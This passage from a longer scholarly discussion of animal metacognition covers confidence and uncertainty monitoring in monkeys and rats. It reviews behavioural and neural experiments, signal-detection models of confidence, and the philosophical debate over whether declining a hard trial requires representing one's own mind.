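Monkeys' confidence can change without a change in their accuracy, which suggests that confidence isn't a direct reading of memory. In 2017, Stephen Ferrigno, Kornell and Jessica Cantlon showed monkeys a sample picture and later had them pick it out from several. The monkeys bet on their accuracy either before or after the test. They bet more on high-contrast pictures, which were easier to see, than on low-contrast ones, although they were no more accurate with them.

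People make the same kind of mistake. They tend to trust a judgement more when the stimulus was easy to take in (psychologists call this ease *fluency*), whether or not the ease made the judgement more accurate. Ferrigno et al. (2019) conclude that monkeys' confidence, like people's, rests at least partly on conspicuous features of the stimuli and on rules of thumb that can fail. They propose comparing how confidence fails in the two species, as well as how well it works.

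The illusion counts against two simple accounts. In one, the monkey inspects the strength of its memory and bets accordingly. In the other, a single response strength determines both the answer and the bet. Both are hard to reconcile with the finding that the contrast changed the bets but not the answers. Some information must affect the bet without improving the answer.

But contrast is a public cue, as visible to the experimenter as to the monkey. A monkey with a long history of perceptual tasks will have found that clear pictures usually go with right answers, and it may have learned to bet high on them. If so, the illusion is an ordinary learned association that misleads the animal when the experimenters break the usual link between clarity and accuracy. Subias and colleagues reply that relying on such a cue doesn't make the behaviour non-metacognitive, because people also use external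 cues when they judge their own knowledge. This objection has some merit. If people base their confidence partly on how clear a picture was, then a monkey that draws the same inference is no less metacognitive than a person who does so. But it may equally follow that some human confidence needs no self-monitoring.

The illusion may also be fragile. Beran and Friedlein, in *Monkey Judgments of Memory*, tested for it in their own monkeys and found that the monkeys' bets did not change with fluency. They also tested for an effect well known in people: predictions of what one will later recall are more accurate when made some time after studying than immediately after. The delay did not change the monkeys' bets either. One positive and one negative result are too few to say how far monkeys share human errors of confidence.

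### Rats

Rats have done better than pigeons on memory tests with a decline option. Victoria Templer, Keith Lee and Aidan Preston (2017) adapted the task to smells, which rats remember well. A rat smelled a sample odour and, after a wait, chose whether to take a test in which it had to find the same odour again. The nine rats were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take, and they carried their use of the decline option over to other odour tests. This transfer addresses Hampton's complaint that the 2007 experiment with noises had no test with new stimuli.

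Hampton wrote in 2019 that the evidence for metacognition in rats was comparatively strong, citing both experiments. This overrates the earlier one, which Foote and Crystal themselves had by then questioned in print. The case for rats depends much more on memory studies.

In a spatial memory task run by Joo and colleagues (2021), rats chose a location they had to remember, then decided how long to wait there for food. Longer waits brought more food if the choice was correct and wasted time if it was wrong. The rats waited longer after correct choices than after errors. Response competition can't explain this difference, because the rats had already chosen when they decided how long to wait, and they had not yet received feedback.

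The team also built a model of how the rats' memories changed over time, and a single quantity derived from it predicted both where a rat went and how long it waited. In the monkeys' fluency illusion, by contrast, the bet depended on something that made no difference to the answer. The rat result also fits a first-order reading, because a rat whose memory strongly favours one location will expect food there and wait for it, without needing any view about its memory. Investigating how a brain might derive such a confidence signal from a choice requires recordings from neurons.

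### Is memory strength about the monkey or about the picture?

If Hampton and Basile are right, a monkey that declines a test is responding to a weak or missing memory, and many researchers would call that self-monitoring. The monkey accepts one trial and declines another with the same wait, screen and two options because the state of its memory differs. It has access to that state that an onlooker lacks, and this seems to be enough to meet the broad definition of metacognition.

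Macaques use the state of their memory to decline a test, ask for another look, and set a bet. Hampton adds that they stop gathering information once they have enough, and keep a memory active when they will need it. This variety strengthens the case, because a signal that can drive so many different actions looks less like a habit tied to one button. Shea and Heyes think experiments should test for this sort of flexibility by looking for transfer from one memory-monitoring task to a range of new ones. They are interested in consciousness, and think it implausible that representing one's own mental state is enough for it by itself.

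However, every use of memory depends on the state of memory. A squirrel that digs where it buried a nut relies on a private memory trace, and without that trace it will dig elsewhere or not at all. Nobody takes this to show that the squirrel monitors its memory. A monkey in Hampton's task may be doing something only slightly more complicated. If it is holding the sample in mind, it has something to look for and expects the test to go well. Otherwise it has nothing to look for, and the sure food is more attractive. On this account, the monkey thinks only about pictures and food. The explanation is simpler still when the test pictures are visible, because "that picture is familiar" can be about the picture, just as "that box is dense" is about the box.

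Supporters of self-monitoring reply that a monkey has no picture in front of it during the wait, so on a trial with no sample it has to react to the absence of a memory, which isn't a property of anything on the screen. This is their best point, but a simple indicator of the kind Hampton describes would be enough to produce the behaviour. A petrol gauge registers that the tank is empty, and drivers act on it, without the car representing anything about itself as a car. Whether an indicator of one's own memory is a metarepresentation depends partly on what one requires of a representation, which is more a philosophical question than an experimental one.

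The experiments do more to decide the narrower question of whether declining and answering depend on the same signal. In the response-strength models they do, because a monkey declines when its answers are too weak to win. The fluency illusion suggests that the signals differ in some conditions. *Blindsight* is another possible case. People with this condition can point to an object that they report not having seen. Similarly, in experiments that Hampton cites, monkeys could report where an image had appeared on trials when they failed to report that there had been an image.

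Hampton suggests that monkeys may be unable to monitor this ability to locate images without detecting them. One could test this by letting a monkey decline location tests on images that it can locate but not detect. If declining depends only on the strength of the best answer, the monkey should accept these tests about as often as tests on visible images that it locates equally well. If declining depends on a separate signal, the monkey should decline tests that it would have passed.

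## How does a brain compute confidence in a choice?

The evidence that leads an animal to a choice also contains what it needs to judge how far to trust that choice. Suppose an animal has to say whether a quantity is above or below zero. Its senses add noise with a standard deviation of *s*, and on this trial it perceives the value *x*. It answers "above" if *x* is positive and "below" if *x* is negative. If it had no reason beforehand to expect one value more than another, the possible true values form a bell curve centred on *x*, again with a standard deviation of *s*. The answer is wrong only if the true value lies on the other side of zero. The probability that it is right is therefore

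Φ(|*x*| / *s*),

where |*x*| is the distance from the perceived value to the boundary, and Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A value perceived exactly on the boundary gives 0.5. Half a standard deviation away gives about 0.69, and one and a half standard deviations away gives about 0.93.

The sign of *x* determines the answer, and its size relative to the noise determines the confidence. *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (Lak, Costa and colleagues, 2014) uses this formula to model rats that classify odours.

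For the same perceived distance from the boundary, the probability of being right depends on the whole set of stimuli the animal expects. If the animal has learned that every stimulus in the session lies exactly two standard deviations from the boundary, on one side or the other, a value perceived half a standard deviation away should give a confidence of 0.88 instead of 0.69.

### Errors on easy trials

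The formula's prediction about errors seems odd at first. The table gives the average confidence the formula produces for stimuli of different difficulty, separately for correct and incorrect choices.

| Distance of the stimulus from the boundary, in standard deviations | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.79 | 0.71 |
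| 1 | 84% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.93 | 0.64 |

As the task gets easier, confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors. The animal gets the easiest stimulus in the table wrong only when noise pushes the perceived value across the boundary. This happens in about one trial in 44, and the value usually lands just past the boundary, where confidence is low.

Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, calls this the folded X pattern, after the shape of the two lines on a graph. He adds that information arriving after the decision should strengthen the pattern, because an animal that has answered wrongly then has more chance to gather evidence against its answer. When people judged the direction of moving dots, stronger extra evidence after they answered did widen the gap between their confidence in correct and wrong answers.

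When a rat's confidence differs between right and wrong choices about the same odour, the difference is useful to experimenters because the odour's difficulty can't produce it. A rat that merely liked easy odours would expect a reward just as strongly after a wrong choice as after a right one.

### Odours and the orbitofrontal cortex

In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues looked for this pattern in the brains of rats. A rat put its nose into a central port, smelled a mixture of two odours, and went to a port on the left or right depending on which odour was stronger. The closer the mixture was to equal parts, the harder the task. The researchers recorded single neurons in the *orbitofrontal cortex*, a region at the front of the brain that many researchers associate with expected reward.

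The firing rates of many of these neurons closely matched the predictions of the confidence model. Kepecs's team argued that the rats could not easily have learned this signal by associating each odour mixture with its outcomes. Each mixture has one reward history, so its learned value should be the same whether the rat is about to be right or wrong.

This argument works against a value attached to the mixture itself, but it leaves open the learning account that Jozefowiez and colleagues proposed for declining. In that account, an animal learns the average reward for each response at each *perceived* intensity, and it can perceive the same mixture differently on two presentations. If the rewards are constant, the learned average is proportional to Φ(|*x*| / *s*). The recordings therefore show that a rat's brain contains a graded signal of the right shape, but not whether the rat calculates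 it from the evidence or has learned it through reward. The recording team thought that fairly simple operations could produce the signal, and that confidence might be a basic part of all decision-making.

The team also tested whether the rats used this kind of information. When rewards were delayed, a rat could either keep waiting or abandon the trial and start another. The rats were more willing to wait when the model predicted higher confidence.

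### Betting with time

Lak and colleagues turned that waiting into a full wager, with ten rats. After choosing a port, a rat had to keep its snout there until water arrived. If the choice was correct, the water came after a delay of half a second to eight seconds, most often a short one. If it was wrong, nothing happened, and the rat eventually gave up and began a new trial. The experimenters also withheld the water on 10 to 15% of correct trials to measure how long the rat would wait after a correct choice.

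A patient rat that waits in vain has to weigh two possibilities. Either its choice was wrong, or the water is late. With each empty second, the first becomes more likely. Lak and colleagues worked out when the rat should leave. Let *C* be its confidence at the start, τ the time constant of the delays (1.5 seconds in their task, with longer delays becoming exponentially rarer), and *k* the average rate at which the rat earns water by moving on to new trials. While it waits, the expected rate of reward at time *t* is

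(1/τ) × *C*e^(−*t*/τ) / (1 − *C* + *C*e^(−*t*/τ)).

The fraction after 1/τ is the updated probability that the choice was right, given that no water has come yet. For a rat that started at 0.93, it drops to about 0.64 after three seconds. The rat should leave when the whole expression falls to *k*, which gives an optimal waiting time of

τ ln[ (*C* / (1 − *C*)) × ((1 − *k*τ) / *k*τ) ].

If *k* were 0.2 rewards per second, for example, a rat that is guessing should wait about 1.3 seconds, one with a confidence of 0.69 about 2.5 seconds, and one with a confidence of 0.93 about 5.2 seconds. The times depend on *k*, but for any *k* a rat should wait longer when it is more confident, so experimenters can use waiting time to measure confidence.

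To compare the model with the rats, Lak and colleagues estimated each animal's noise from its accuracy, then adjusted *k* to match its overall spread of waiting times, allowing for some error in the rat's sense of time. They did not fit the model to the relation between waiting and accuracy, so the agreement there is more impressive. At intermediate difficulty, all ten rats were more accurate on trials where they later waited longer, with accuracy rising from chance for the shortest waits to nearly perfect for the longest. Easier mixtures led to longer waits when the rat was right and shorter waits when it was wrong, matching the predictions for confidence in the table.

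The previous trial also affected how long some rats waited. Seven of the ten waited longer on trials that followed a correct choice, and five waited longer on trials that followed a long wait. Neither effect changed how waiting time depended on confidence, but both show that a wager also reflects what the animal expects from the task.

The waiting task avoids a problem with the opt-out response that Fleming and Dolan (2012) describe in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*. When an animal opts out, it gives no answer to score, and when it answers, it gives no sign of doubt, so the two measures never come from the same trial. In the waiting task, the experimenter gets both an answer and a graded bet, the time the animal is willing to wait, on every error trial and some of the correct ones. Lak and colleagues add that an animal might opt out because it notices that it is inattentive,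 a possibility Hampton raised for memory tests.

### Silencing the region

Recording a signal can't show that the animal uses it, so Lak's team switched off the orbitofrontal cortex. They implanted thin tubes in nine rats and infused muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, on alternate testing days. On the other days the rats received saline or nothing. After examining the brains, the team based its main analysis on the four rats whose tubes had all reached the intended part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

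These rats classified odours as accurately with the region silenced as before, and waited about as long on average. But they waited less than usual after correct choices and longer than usual after errors. The index of how well waiting time distinguished correct choices from errors fell in all four animals.

The unchanged average wait is evidence that the drug did not just make the rats impatient or lead them to expect less water, since either should have shortened every wait. The rats with misplaced tubes provide further evidence. In three of them, the tubes lay too far to the side, and the drug affected neither accuracy nor waiting. In two others, the tubes also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smell, and the rats became worse at classifying the odours. The main effect was consistent across four rats, but that is a small sample.

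The result counts against the simplest response-strength model of these tasks, in which a single strength determines both what the animal chooses and how much it bets on that choice. A learning theorist could still argue that the orbitofrontal cortex stores a separate learned link between strength and waiting, which the drug disabled. Either way, the choice and the bet may use the same evidence but must depend on partly separate processes. Lak and colleagues leave open whether the orbitofrontal cortex calculates confidence or receives it from elsewhere, but they think it more likely that other areas calculate choice and confidence together and pass the result on.

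People show similar dissociations. Fleming and Dolan examine what some researchers call the direct translation hypothesis, that confidence depends only on the evidence behind the choice. If so, two conditions with the same accuracy should produce the same confidence, and people who perform better should also be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Experiments have contradicted both predictions. The monkeys that bet more on clear pictures without recognising them any better are a counterexample to the first. The formula at the start of this section therefore describes what a brain could calculate from its evidence, but real confidence also reflects other cues or noise.

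### The same neurons in another task

If neurons signalled confidence only about odours, they might just be part of how the rats process smells. In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2020), Masset, Ott and colleagues argued that a confidence signal must be abstract to support metacognition, meaning that it should appear whatever the source of the information and guide more than one kind of behaviour.

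Rats made decisions about odours and about sounds, and single orbitofrontal neurons carried the same statistical confidence signal in both tasks. The activity of these neurons also predicted how long the rat would wait on the current trial and how it would adjust its choices on later ones.

This makes it hard to treat the signal as a habit attached to one stimulus or one action. It is less clear that abstraction makes a signal metacognitive, because an animal can learn several actions in response to a single cue. A dog, for example, may learn both to sit and to come at the sight of a biscuit. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, accept that animals use internal signals of this sort, and note that some animals' behaviour follows neural signals more closely than it follows the stimulus. But they point out that a strong confidence signal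 could trigger reward-seeking automatically, without the animal having to learn that seeking the reward tends to succeed when the signal is present.

### Monkeys, moving dots and a sure target

Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen published the main monkey experiment in 2009. *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review of confidence and error monitoring, describes the procedure. A macaque watched a cloud of dots, some of which moved together, and reported their direction by looking at one of two targets beside the cloud. A correct choice earned a reward and an error did not. On some trials the experimenters also offered a third target, which gave a smaller but guaranteed reward.

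While the monkey watched, the team recorded neurons in the *lateral intraparietal area*, a part of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements. Each neuron responds to a particular place in view. If a target is there, the neuron's firing rate rises as evidence accumulates for that target and falls as evidence accumulates for the other. The rate changes more steeply when the motion is strong.

The monkeys tended to take the sure target when this activity was at an intermediate level. According to a later modelling study, *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, a neuron was most active when the monkey went on to choose the target in the neuron's field, less active when it took the sure target, and least active when it chose the opposite target. The same scale of activity therefore represents both the choice and the confidence in it, which is higher nearer either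 end. Intermediate activity corresponds to the middle band in the signal detection example.

Fleming stresses that the firing predicted whether the monkey would opt out even when the dots were the same. The monkey was responding to the evidence as its brain had registered it on that occasion. A learned list of stimuli that had led to errors before cannot explain this, but an account based on the perceived stimulus can, because that is what the neurons record. Fleming places the activity in what he calls a world-centred frame of reference, since it concerns how well the stimulus supports each response. He considers the opt-out task ambiguous because an animal can solve it using either uncertainty about the stimulus or confidence in itself, and he doubts that behaviour or neural data alone can decide between them.

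Komura and colleagues used a drug to inactivate the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, in monkeys that could opt out of a trial. The monkeys opted out more often but categorised the stimuli as well as before. Lak and colleagues object that the drug might have made the monkeys more cautious or less attentive, rather than less confident. The waiting task could have distinguished these possibilities, because it measures how closely an animal's waiting time tracks whether its answer was correct, as well as how long it waits.

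Later research has tried to identify what the parietal neurons calculate. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, built a single model that explains how accurately monkeys judge the direction of the dots and predicts their bets. The model uses Bayesian inference with incomplete information about the task, which is enough to reproduce several known mismatches between confidence and accuracy. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that an animal uses a crude rule of thumb.

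*Natural statistics* used reinforcement learning to train a network on a visual discrimination task in which it could decline to choose and take a small, certain reward instead. The network came to represent its decisions and its confidence with one common variable, much as the parietal neurons do. It had no separate part built in for confidence.

In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) examine how the brain could represent confidence when a monkey decides for itself how long to watch. On the usual account, evidence for the two directions accumulates in a race, and the monkey answers when one side reaches a threshold. The winning side then always stops at the same level, so that level can't show whether the race was close. Zylberberg and Shadlen recorded many parietal neurons at once and found that, shortly before the monkey answered,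 the population carried information about whether the answer would be correct. They calculated that this information would be enough to produce the patterns of confidence that people show. It is not yet known how far a monkey's bets depend on it.

### Reward, signal strength or being right

The signal in these recordings could represent at least three things: how much reward to expect, how strong the evidence is, or how likely the animal's own choice is to be correct. The three usually rise and fall together in the tasks described so far.

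The folded X cannot distinguish between the last two accounts. In 2018 William Adler and Wei Ji Ma argued that the pattern is not unique to the model in which confidence is the probability of being right. Suppose, using the numbers from the start of the section, that an animal never calculates a probability and its confidence is just the distance between the perceived value and the boundary. For a stimulus on the boundary, that distance averages 0.80 standard deviations whether the answer is right or wrong. For a stimulus two standard deviations away, it averages 2.06 when the animal is right and 0.37 when it is wrong, so the lines diverge in the same way. Any quantity that rises steadily with the probability of being right would predict the same directions of change, although Lak and colleagues write that only models that take that probability into account could explain their waiting times.

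An experimenter must vary the noise to separate signal strength from the probability of being right. A choice based on a value perceived two units from the boundary has a 98% chance of being right if the noise has a standard deviation of one unit, and a 69% chance if the standard deviation is four. An animal that relies on distance will be equally confident in both cases. *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Aitchison, Bang and colleagues, 2015) organised its comparison of human confidence models around the same distinction.

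Evidence that brains take noise into account comes mainly from studies of people. Geurts and colleagues asked volunteers to judge the tilt of a pattern of stripes and used brain scans to estimate how precisely the visual cortex represented it on each trial. When the representation was less precise, the volunteers were less confident, even though the pattern had not changed. The 2025 study *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* trained models to locate sounds and identify pitch and to report how uncertain each estimate was. People's bets on the same tasks closely followed the models' uncertainty. Fleming notes, however, that when an illusion makes people consistently choose the wrong answer, their confidence often follows the illusion too. Some researchers therefore define confidence as the probability that one would make the same choice again,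 which in a task with no illusion is nearly the same as the probability of being correct.

Bang and Fleming ran a more elaborate experiment in 2018, again with people. Volunteers watched drifting dots, then saw a line and judged whether the motion had been clockwise or anticlockwise of it. The motion could be clear or muddled, and the line could be close to its direction or far from it, so a volunteer could see the motion clearly and still face a hard decision. Activity in visual and parietal areas varied with the clarity of the motion, while activity further forward, in the medial prefrontal cortex, varied with confidence in the choice. The parietal result suggests caution about the monkey findings, because the monkeys' task did not separate clarity from confidence in this way.

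Lak's task can't separate confidence from expected reward. Each correct choice earned the same amount of water, so the expected reward was always the confidence multiplied by a constant. Lak and colleagues describe confidence as an example of an *inferred value*, which the brain works out on the spot instead of retrieving from past experience. Varying the amount of water would show whether a neuron follows expected reward or confidence. A 69% chance of three drops is worth about 2.1 drops, and a 93% chance of two drops about 1.9, so an expected-reward signal should be higher in the first case and a confidence signal in the second. The test has to use neural recordings rather than waiting times, because a rat should wait longer for more water however sure it is.

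Experimenters have since trained rats on a task that combines perceptual decisions with decisions about value. The orbitofrontal neurons they recorded fell into distinct groups, each tracking one variable in a model of the rats' choices. One group tracked decision confidence. This is good evidence that the region encodes more than a single combined signal of how attractive a reward is.

The region also contributes to behavior that has little to do with judging a finished choice. Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, had mice listen for a change in a sound. The sounds were the same in every block of trials, but in some blocks they were a less reliable guide to reward, and the mice responded later. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex weakened this adjustment, which the mice made before committing to any response.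 Longer waiting here went with *less* certainty, so experimenters need a model of the particular task before they can treat waiting as a measure of confidence.

None of these manipulations separates the probability that the choice was correct from the probability that water will come at this port. In the odour task a wrong choice never brings water, and a correct one always does except on the few trials when the experimenters withhold it, so the same formula serves for both. An experimenter could try to separate them by sometimes letting the rat smell the mixture and then using a light to direct it to a port, with the light right half the time. If the rat had perceived the mixture one and a half standard deviations on the "left" side and the light sent it left, it should wait about five seconds, using the earlier value of *k*. If the light sent it right, the chance of water would be only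 7%, and it should leave at once.

Rats may well be able to do this, since it requires only an estimate of where the water is. The activity of their orbitofrontal confidence cells would be more interesting. If the cells fired on these trials just as they do after free choices, their signal would be a forecast of whether a port will give water. If they fired that way only when the rat had made the choice itself, the signal would be much harder to describe without mentioning the rat's own performance.

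## Does acting on uncertainty require a representation of one's own mind?

Recordings from rats and monkeys show that their brains carry graded signals that predict whether a choice will be rewarded, and the waiting experiments show that rats act on something similar. A monkey that declines a hard trial could be using such a signal to assess its own state of mind, or only to predict what will happen if it presses a button. Peter Carruthers has argued since 2003 that predicting the outcome is enough to pass these tests. He accepts that monkeys think about what to do, but denies that they also need to think about their own thinking.

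### Strong and weak beliefs

A review by Smith's team offered two explanations for why an animal declines a trial. Either the stimulus controls the response by association, or the animal responds to its own uncertainty. In *Monitoring without metacognition*, Carruthers (2003) replied that this is a false dichotomy, because an animal could decline because of what it believes and wants, which is neither a conditioned reaction nor a thought about its own mind. He added that people who say they declined because they felt unsure are interpreting their choice, not reporting what caused it.

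By 2008 he had extended the argument from tests of perception to tests of memory and to the search for missing information. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs and desires come in different strengths. A monkey can believe strongly or weakly that a box is dense, and it can want food a lot or a little.
2. These strengths combine to give each possible action, or plan, a strength of its own.
3. When a box is hard to classify, the plans to press "sparse" and "dense" are almost equally strong, and small fluctuations decide which is ahead at any moment.
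4. Some species have a gatekeeping mechanism. When conflicting plans are too close in strength, it holds back whichever happens to be ahead and starts some other behaviour, such as looking for more information.
5. None of this requires a belief about a belief.

So declining can be explained without metarepresentation.

The fifth step relies on the difference between how strong a belief is and what it is about. A strong belief and a weak belief that the box is dense are both about the box, but they differ in how readily the monkey acts on them. Similarly, a very thirsty dog drinks more eagerly than a slightly thirsty one without having any belief about how thirsty it is.

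To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose food is worth 1 to the monkey and a time-out −0.6. If it believes to degree 0.95 that a box is dense, the plan to press "dense" has a strength of 0.92 (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.6) and the plan to press "sparse" has a strength of −0.52. The gap is 1.44, so the monkey presses "dense". If it believes to degree 0.52 that the box is dense, the two strengths are about 0.23 and 0.17. The gap is only 0.06, so the gatekeeper intervenes.

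Carruthers's account resembles the response-strength model, except that the animal works out what to do from what it currently believes and wants, whereas in the associative models a response is attractive because it has earned food in the past. If the experimenter replaced the food with something the monkey disliked, and the monkey knew it, both plans would weaken before any new trial, but a habit would take time to fade. Carruthers's account also explains behavior on new tasks more easily, because a monkey can have a weak belief about an unfamiliar kind of stimulus as soon as it sees it.

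Carruthers also claimed that the first-order explanation is simpler, but Heyes's point that an explanation can be simple in many ways applies here too. Without the appeal to simplicity, his argument still shows that declining a trial is poor evidence for metarepresentation, but not that monkeys lack it.

### Controlling a process and representing it

In 2009 Carruthers published a broader theory that people know their own minds by applying *mindreading*, the ability to work out what others think, to themselves. The theory implies that an animal that can't read minds can't represent its own mind either, and animals that decline hard trials were an obvious problem for it. *Metacognition is Prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009) pressed that objection. Most of the group that ran the macaque experiments, including Smith, co-wrote it.

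Couchman and colleagues mainly argue that Carruthers's gatekeeper is itself a metacognitive process, because it assesses whether the output of first-order thinking is good enough to produce a correct response and changes the animal's strategy if it isn't. On their reading, Carruthers set out to explain the data without metacognition but had to reintroduce it under another name.

They also complained that Carruthers had relied on the field's oldest experiments. In the deferred-feedback study of 2006, they argued, declining followed the monkey's own division of the scale and not any first-order cue. They treat "first-order" as if it meant "driven by stimuli and rewards", and deferred feedback does make that kind of explanation harder. But Carruthers's account also predicts that declining will follow the monkey's own division, because its belief that a box is dense should be weakest near the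 point where it divides sparse from dense.

The complaint about the gatekeeper needs a different answer. In *Comparative Metacognition* (2019), Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams distinguish a process that is *above* another from one that is *about* it. A process is above another if it controls the other or monitors its output. It is about the other only if it represents it. They argue that research on human metacognition has always used the term in the second sense. Their counterexample to the looser usage is attention, which controls perception, though nobody thinks that paying attention to a bird is metacognition. The brain also constantly monitors things that a person is not attending to, and redirects attention when one of them seems relevant. It does so by assessing the sounds and sights themselves, so it needs no representation of hearing or seeing.

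They call a process metacognitive only if something in the animal represents the animal's own cognitive state, but they don't require the animal to have the concept of uncertainty. They allow that it might monitor its states in something like the way it perceives a colour, or think about one of them without knowing what kind of state it is. Similarly, a walker who sees a shadowy shape in the forest can think "that might be dangerous" without realising that the shape is a bear, even though the thought is about the bear.

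The comparison with attention doesn't quite fit the gatekeeper. The system that redirects attention responds to what perceptions are *of*, while the gatekeeper responds to how strong two plans are, which is a fact about the plans rather than the box. Whether that amounts to representing the plans probably depends on how the mechanism is built. In one design, each plan suppresses the other, and when they are equally strong neither gets far enough to move the monkey's hand. Nothing in that design represents how close the plans are in strength. In another, a separate circuit measures the difference in strength and sends the result to the systems that choose between answering, waiting and looking again. That signal is much more naturally described as representing something about the monkey's own decision. Carruthers's description fits both designs, so neither side can settle the matter by analysing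 the word "gatekeeper".

Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, also does not equate metacognition with the gatekeeping mechanism, but he rejects a return to associative explanations.

### Appraising the risk

The gatekeeper has another problem, unrelated to metacognition. A monkey offered two identical grapes has two equally strong plans, yet it takes a grape rather than refusing to choose or looking for information. So having plans of similar strength can't be enough to make an animal hold back.

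In 2012 Carruthers and J. Brendan Ritchie avoided this difficulty by suggesting that the animal declines because it dislikes its prospects. Carruthers and Williams base the idea on research into *prospection*, the way people make decisions without talking themselves through the options. People imagine each available action, anticipate its likely result, and respond emotionally to that result. A monkey facing a hard box would imagine pressing "sparse", then "dense", and anticipate a dull time-out without food as a likely result of either. Declining leads straight to the next trial, so it feels like the better choice. With the two grapes, both actions look good and the monkey just picks one.

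The two accounts predict different behavior for the hard box in the earlier example, where the plan to press "dense" was worth about 0.23. A gatekeeper would stop the monkey from answering because the other plan was worth nearly as much. A monkey that appraised its prospects by those numbers would answer, unless it expected more than 0.23 from moving on to the next trial.

The risk account is also less exposed to Couchman's objection. The monkey appraises an imagined action and its outcome, both of which belong to the world. The thought "pressing this will probably end badly" doesn't mention the monkey's beliefs. The "probably" does come from the weakness of the monkey's belief about the box, but Carruthers can say that weak beliefs directly produce weak expectations. Someone who half expects rain decides whether to take an umbrella without first checking how firmly she holds the belief.

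Carruthers treats memory tests in the same way. A person who took one might explain afterwards that she accepted the test when she could remember the picture. He says both she and the monkey could have followed a rule that doesn't mention memory: take the test if this picture was on the screen, and otherwise decline. To apply it, the monkey has to ask itself what was on the screen, which is a question about the screen rather than about its own memory.

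### The capuchins

Capuchins hardly ever declined trials in the dot task, and they became the main test of the risk account. Couchman and colleagues treated the capuchins' reluctance to decline as evidence against all first-order explanations. They argued that capuchins and pigeons are good at first-order tasks and have every first-order reason to decline, so if these animals still don't, declining must depend on a kind of psychology that the animals lack.

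Carruthers and Ritchie proposed instead that capuchins might be less sensitive to risk than macaques, partly because the two species forage differently. A capuchin that guesses between two answers still gets food half the time, and it may not mind the wrong guesses enough to use the decline button.

*Closing the Gap in Uncertainty Monitoring* (Beran, Perdue and Smith, 2014) describes a task in which monkeys had to find the largest of six shapes on a screen, so a blind guess succeeded only about 17% of the time. All the rhesus macaques, including some that had never used the decline response before, avoided the most difficult trials. Most of the capuchins now sometimes declined too, but less often than the macaques.

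Beran, Perdue and colleagues (2015), in *Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Modulate Their Use of an Uncertainty Response*, compared trials with two options and trials with six, and found that the capuchins declined trials more often when there were six. Reward rate did not appear to explain the difference, so the experimenters attributed it to the degree of risk.

Suppose that food is worth one point to both species, but an error feels like a loss of half a point to a capuchin and two points to a macaque. A capuchin should then answer whenever its chance of being right is above one third, and a macaque only when its chance is above two thirds. With two options the chance is never below one half, so the capuchin should answer every trial, however well it can tell hard trials from easy ones. With six options a guess is right only one time in six, so the capuchin should decline when it would be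 guessing. The macaque should decline more often, because it also turns down trials where its chance is between one third and two thirds. These invented values reproduce the main pattern of both experiments.

The result counts against the gatekeeper more than against metacognition. When a monkey has no idea which answer is right, its plans are equally close whether there are two or six of them. A gatekeeper that measured only closeness should therefore have stopped the capuchins on both kinds of trial, and if capuchins have no gatekeeper, they should have stopped on neither. The finding also undermines Couchman's claim that capuchins can't draw on the mental processes needed to decline trials. The pigeon evidence is also weaker than Couchman's group suggested. In the pooled studies, pigeons declined hard trials about as selectively as rats did, although declining didn't make the pigeons more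 accurate.

Carruthers and Williams say that the capuchin experiments confirmed the prediction. The experiments did confirm that risk matters, but the experimenters, including Smith, interpret the data differently. They suggest that New World monkeys such as capuchins may differ from macaques in how much risk they tolerate, not in their access to metacognitive states. On that view, a capuchin may feel unsure on two-option trials and answer anyway. In the arithmetic above, risk tolerance sets the cut-off of one third or two thirds. It doesn't explain how the monkey estimates its chance of success on a given trial, which both sides' explanations require.

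It is hard for the risk account to explain why capuchins had rarely declined in the two-option task, even when an error brought an extremely long time-out. If a monkey appraises risk by imagining the outcome, a worse outcome should deter it just as a less probable reward does. Capuchins may hardly mind time-outs, in which case they declined the six-option trials for some reason other than avoiding time-outs, perhaps because a guess with a 17% chance of food wasn't worth the effort. "Risk" covers both the chance of failing and how bad failing would be, and capuchins seem to respond mainly to the chance.

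### Procedural metacognition

Joëlle Proust, a philosopher at the Institut Jean Nicod, thinks the estimate comes largely from how the animal's own thinking is going. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, Proust (2019) uses the broad definition of metacognition. She uses the term *procedural metacognition* for cases where an animal monitors or controls its own cognitive activity without concepts of mental states. She contrasts this with conceptual metacognition, in which people judge themselves using beliefs and theories about their own minds.

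The idea draws on the psychologist Asher Koriat's research on human memory. When people judge whether they will be able to remember something, they rely heavily on cues from the process of remembering, such as how quickly an answer starts to come to mind or how many alternatives come with it. They are unaware of using these cues, but they do notice a feeling, such as that a name is familiar or an answer is wrong, and this feeling guides what they do next. Proust thinks that animals and very young children also have such feelings and can act on them without any idea of what a memory is.

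On Proust's account, the brain would learn by reinforcement which cues to trust, and the feedback can come from the activity itself as well as from the world. The brain keeps a running average of how confident it has been and how things turned out, and compares its present confidence with that average. Cues that have accompanied past success gain weight. This could help explain how a macaque managed under deferred feedback, since internal feedback would give it some information about each trial before any food arrived.

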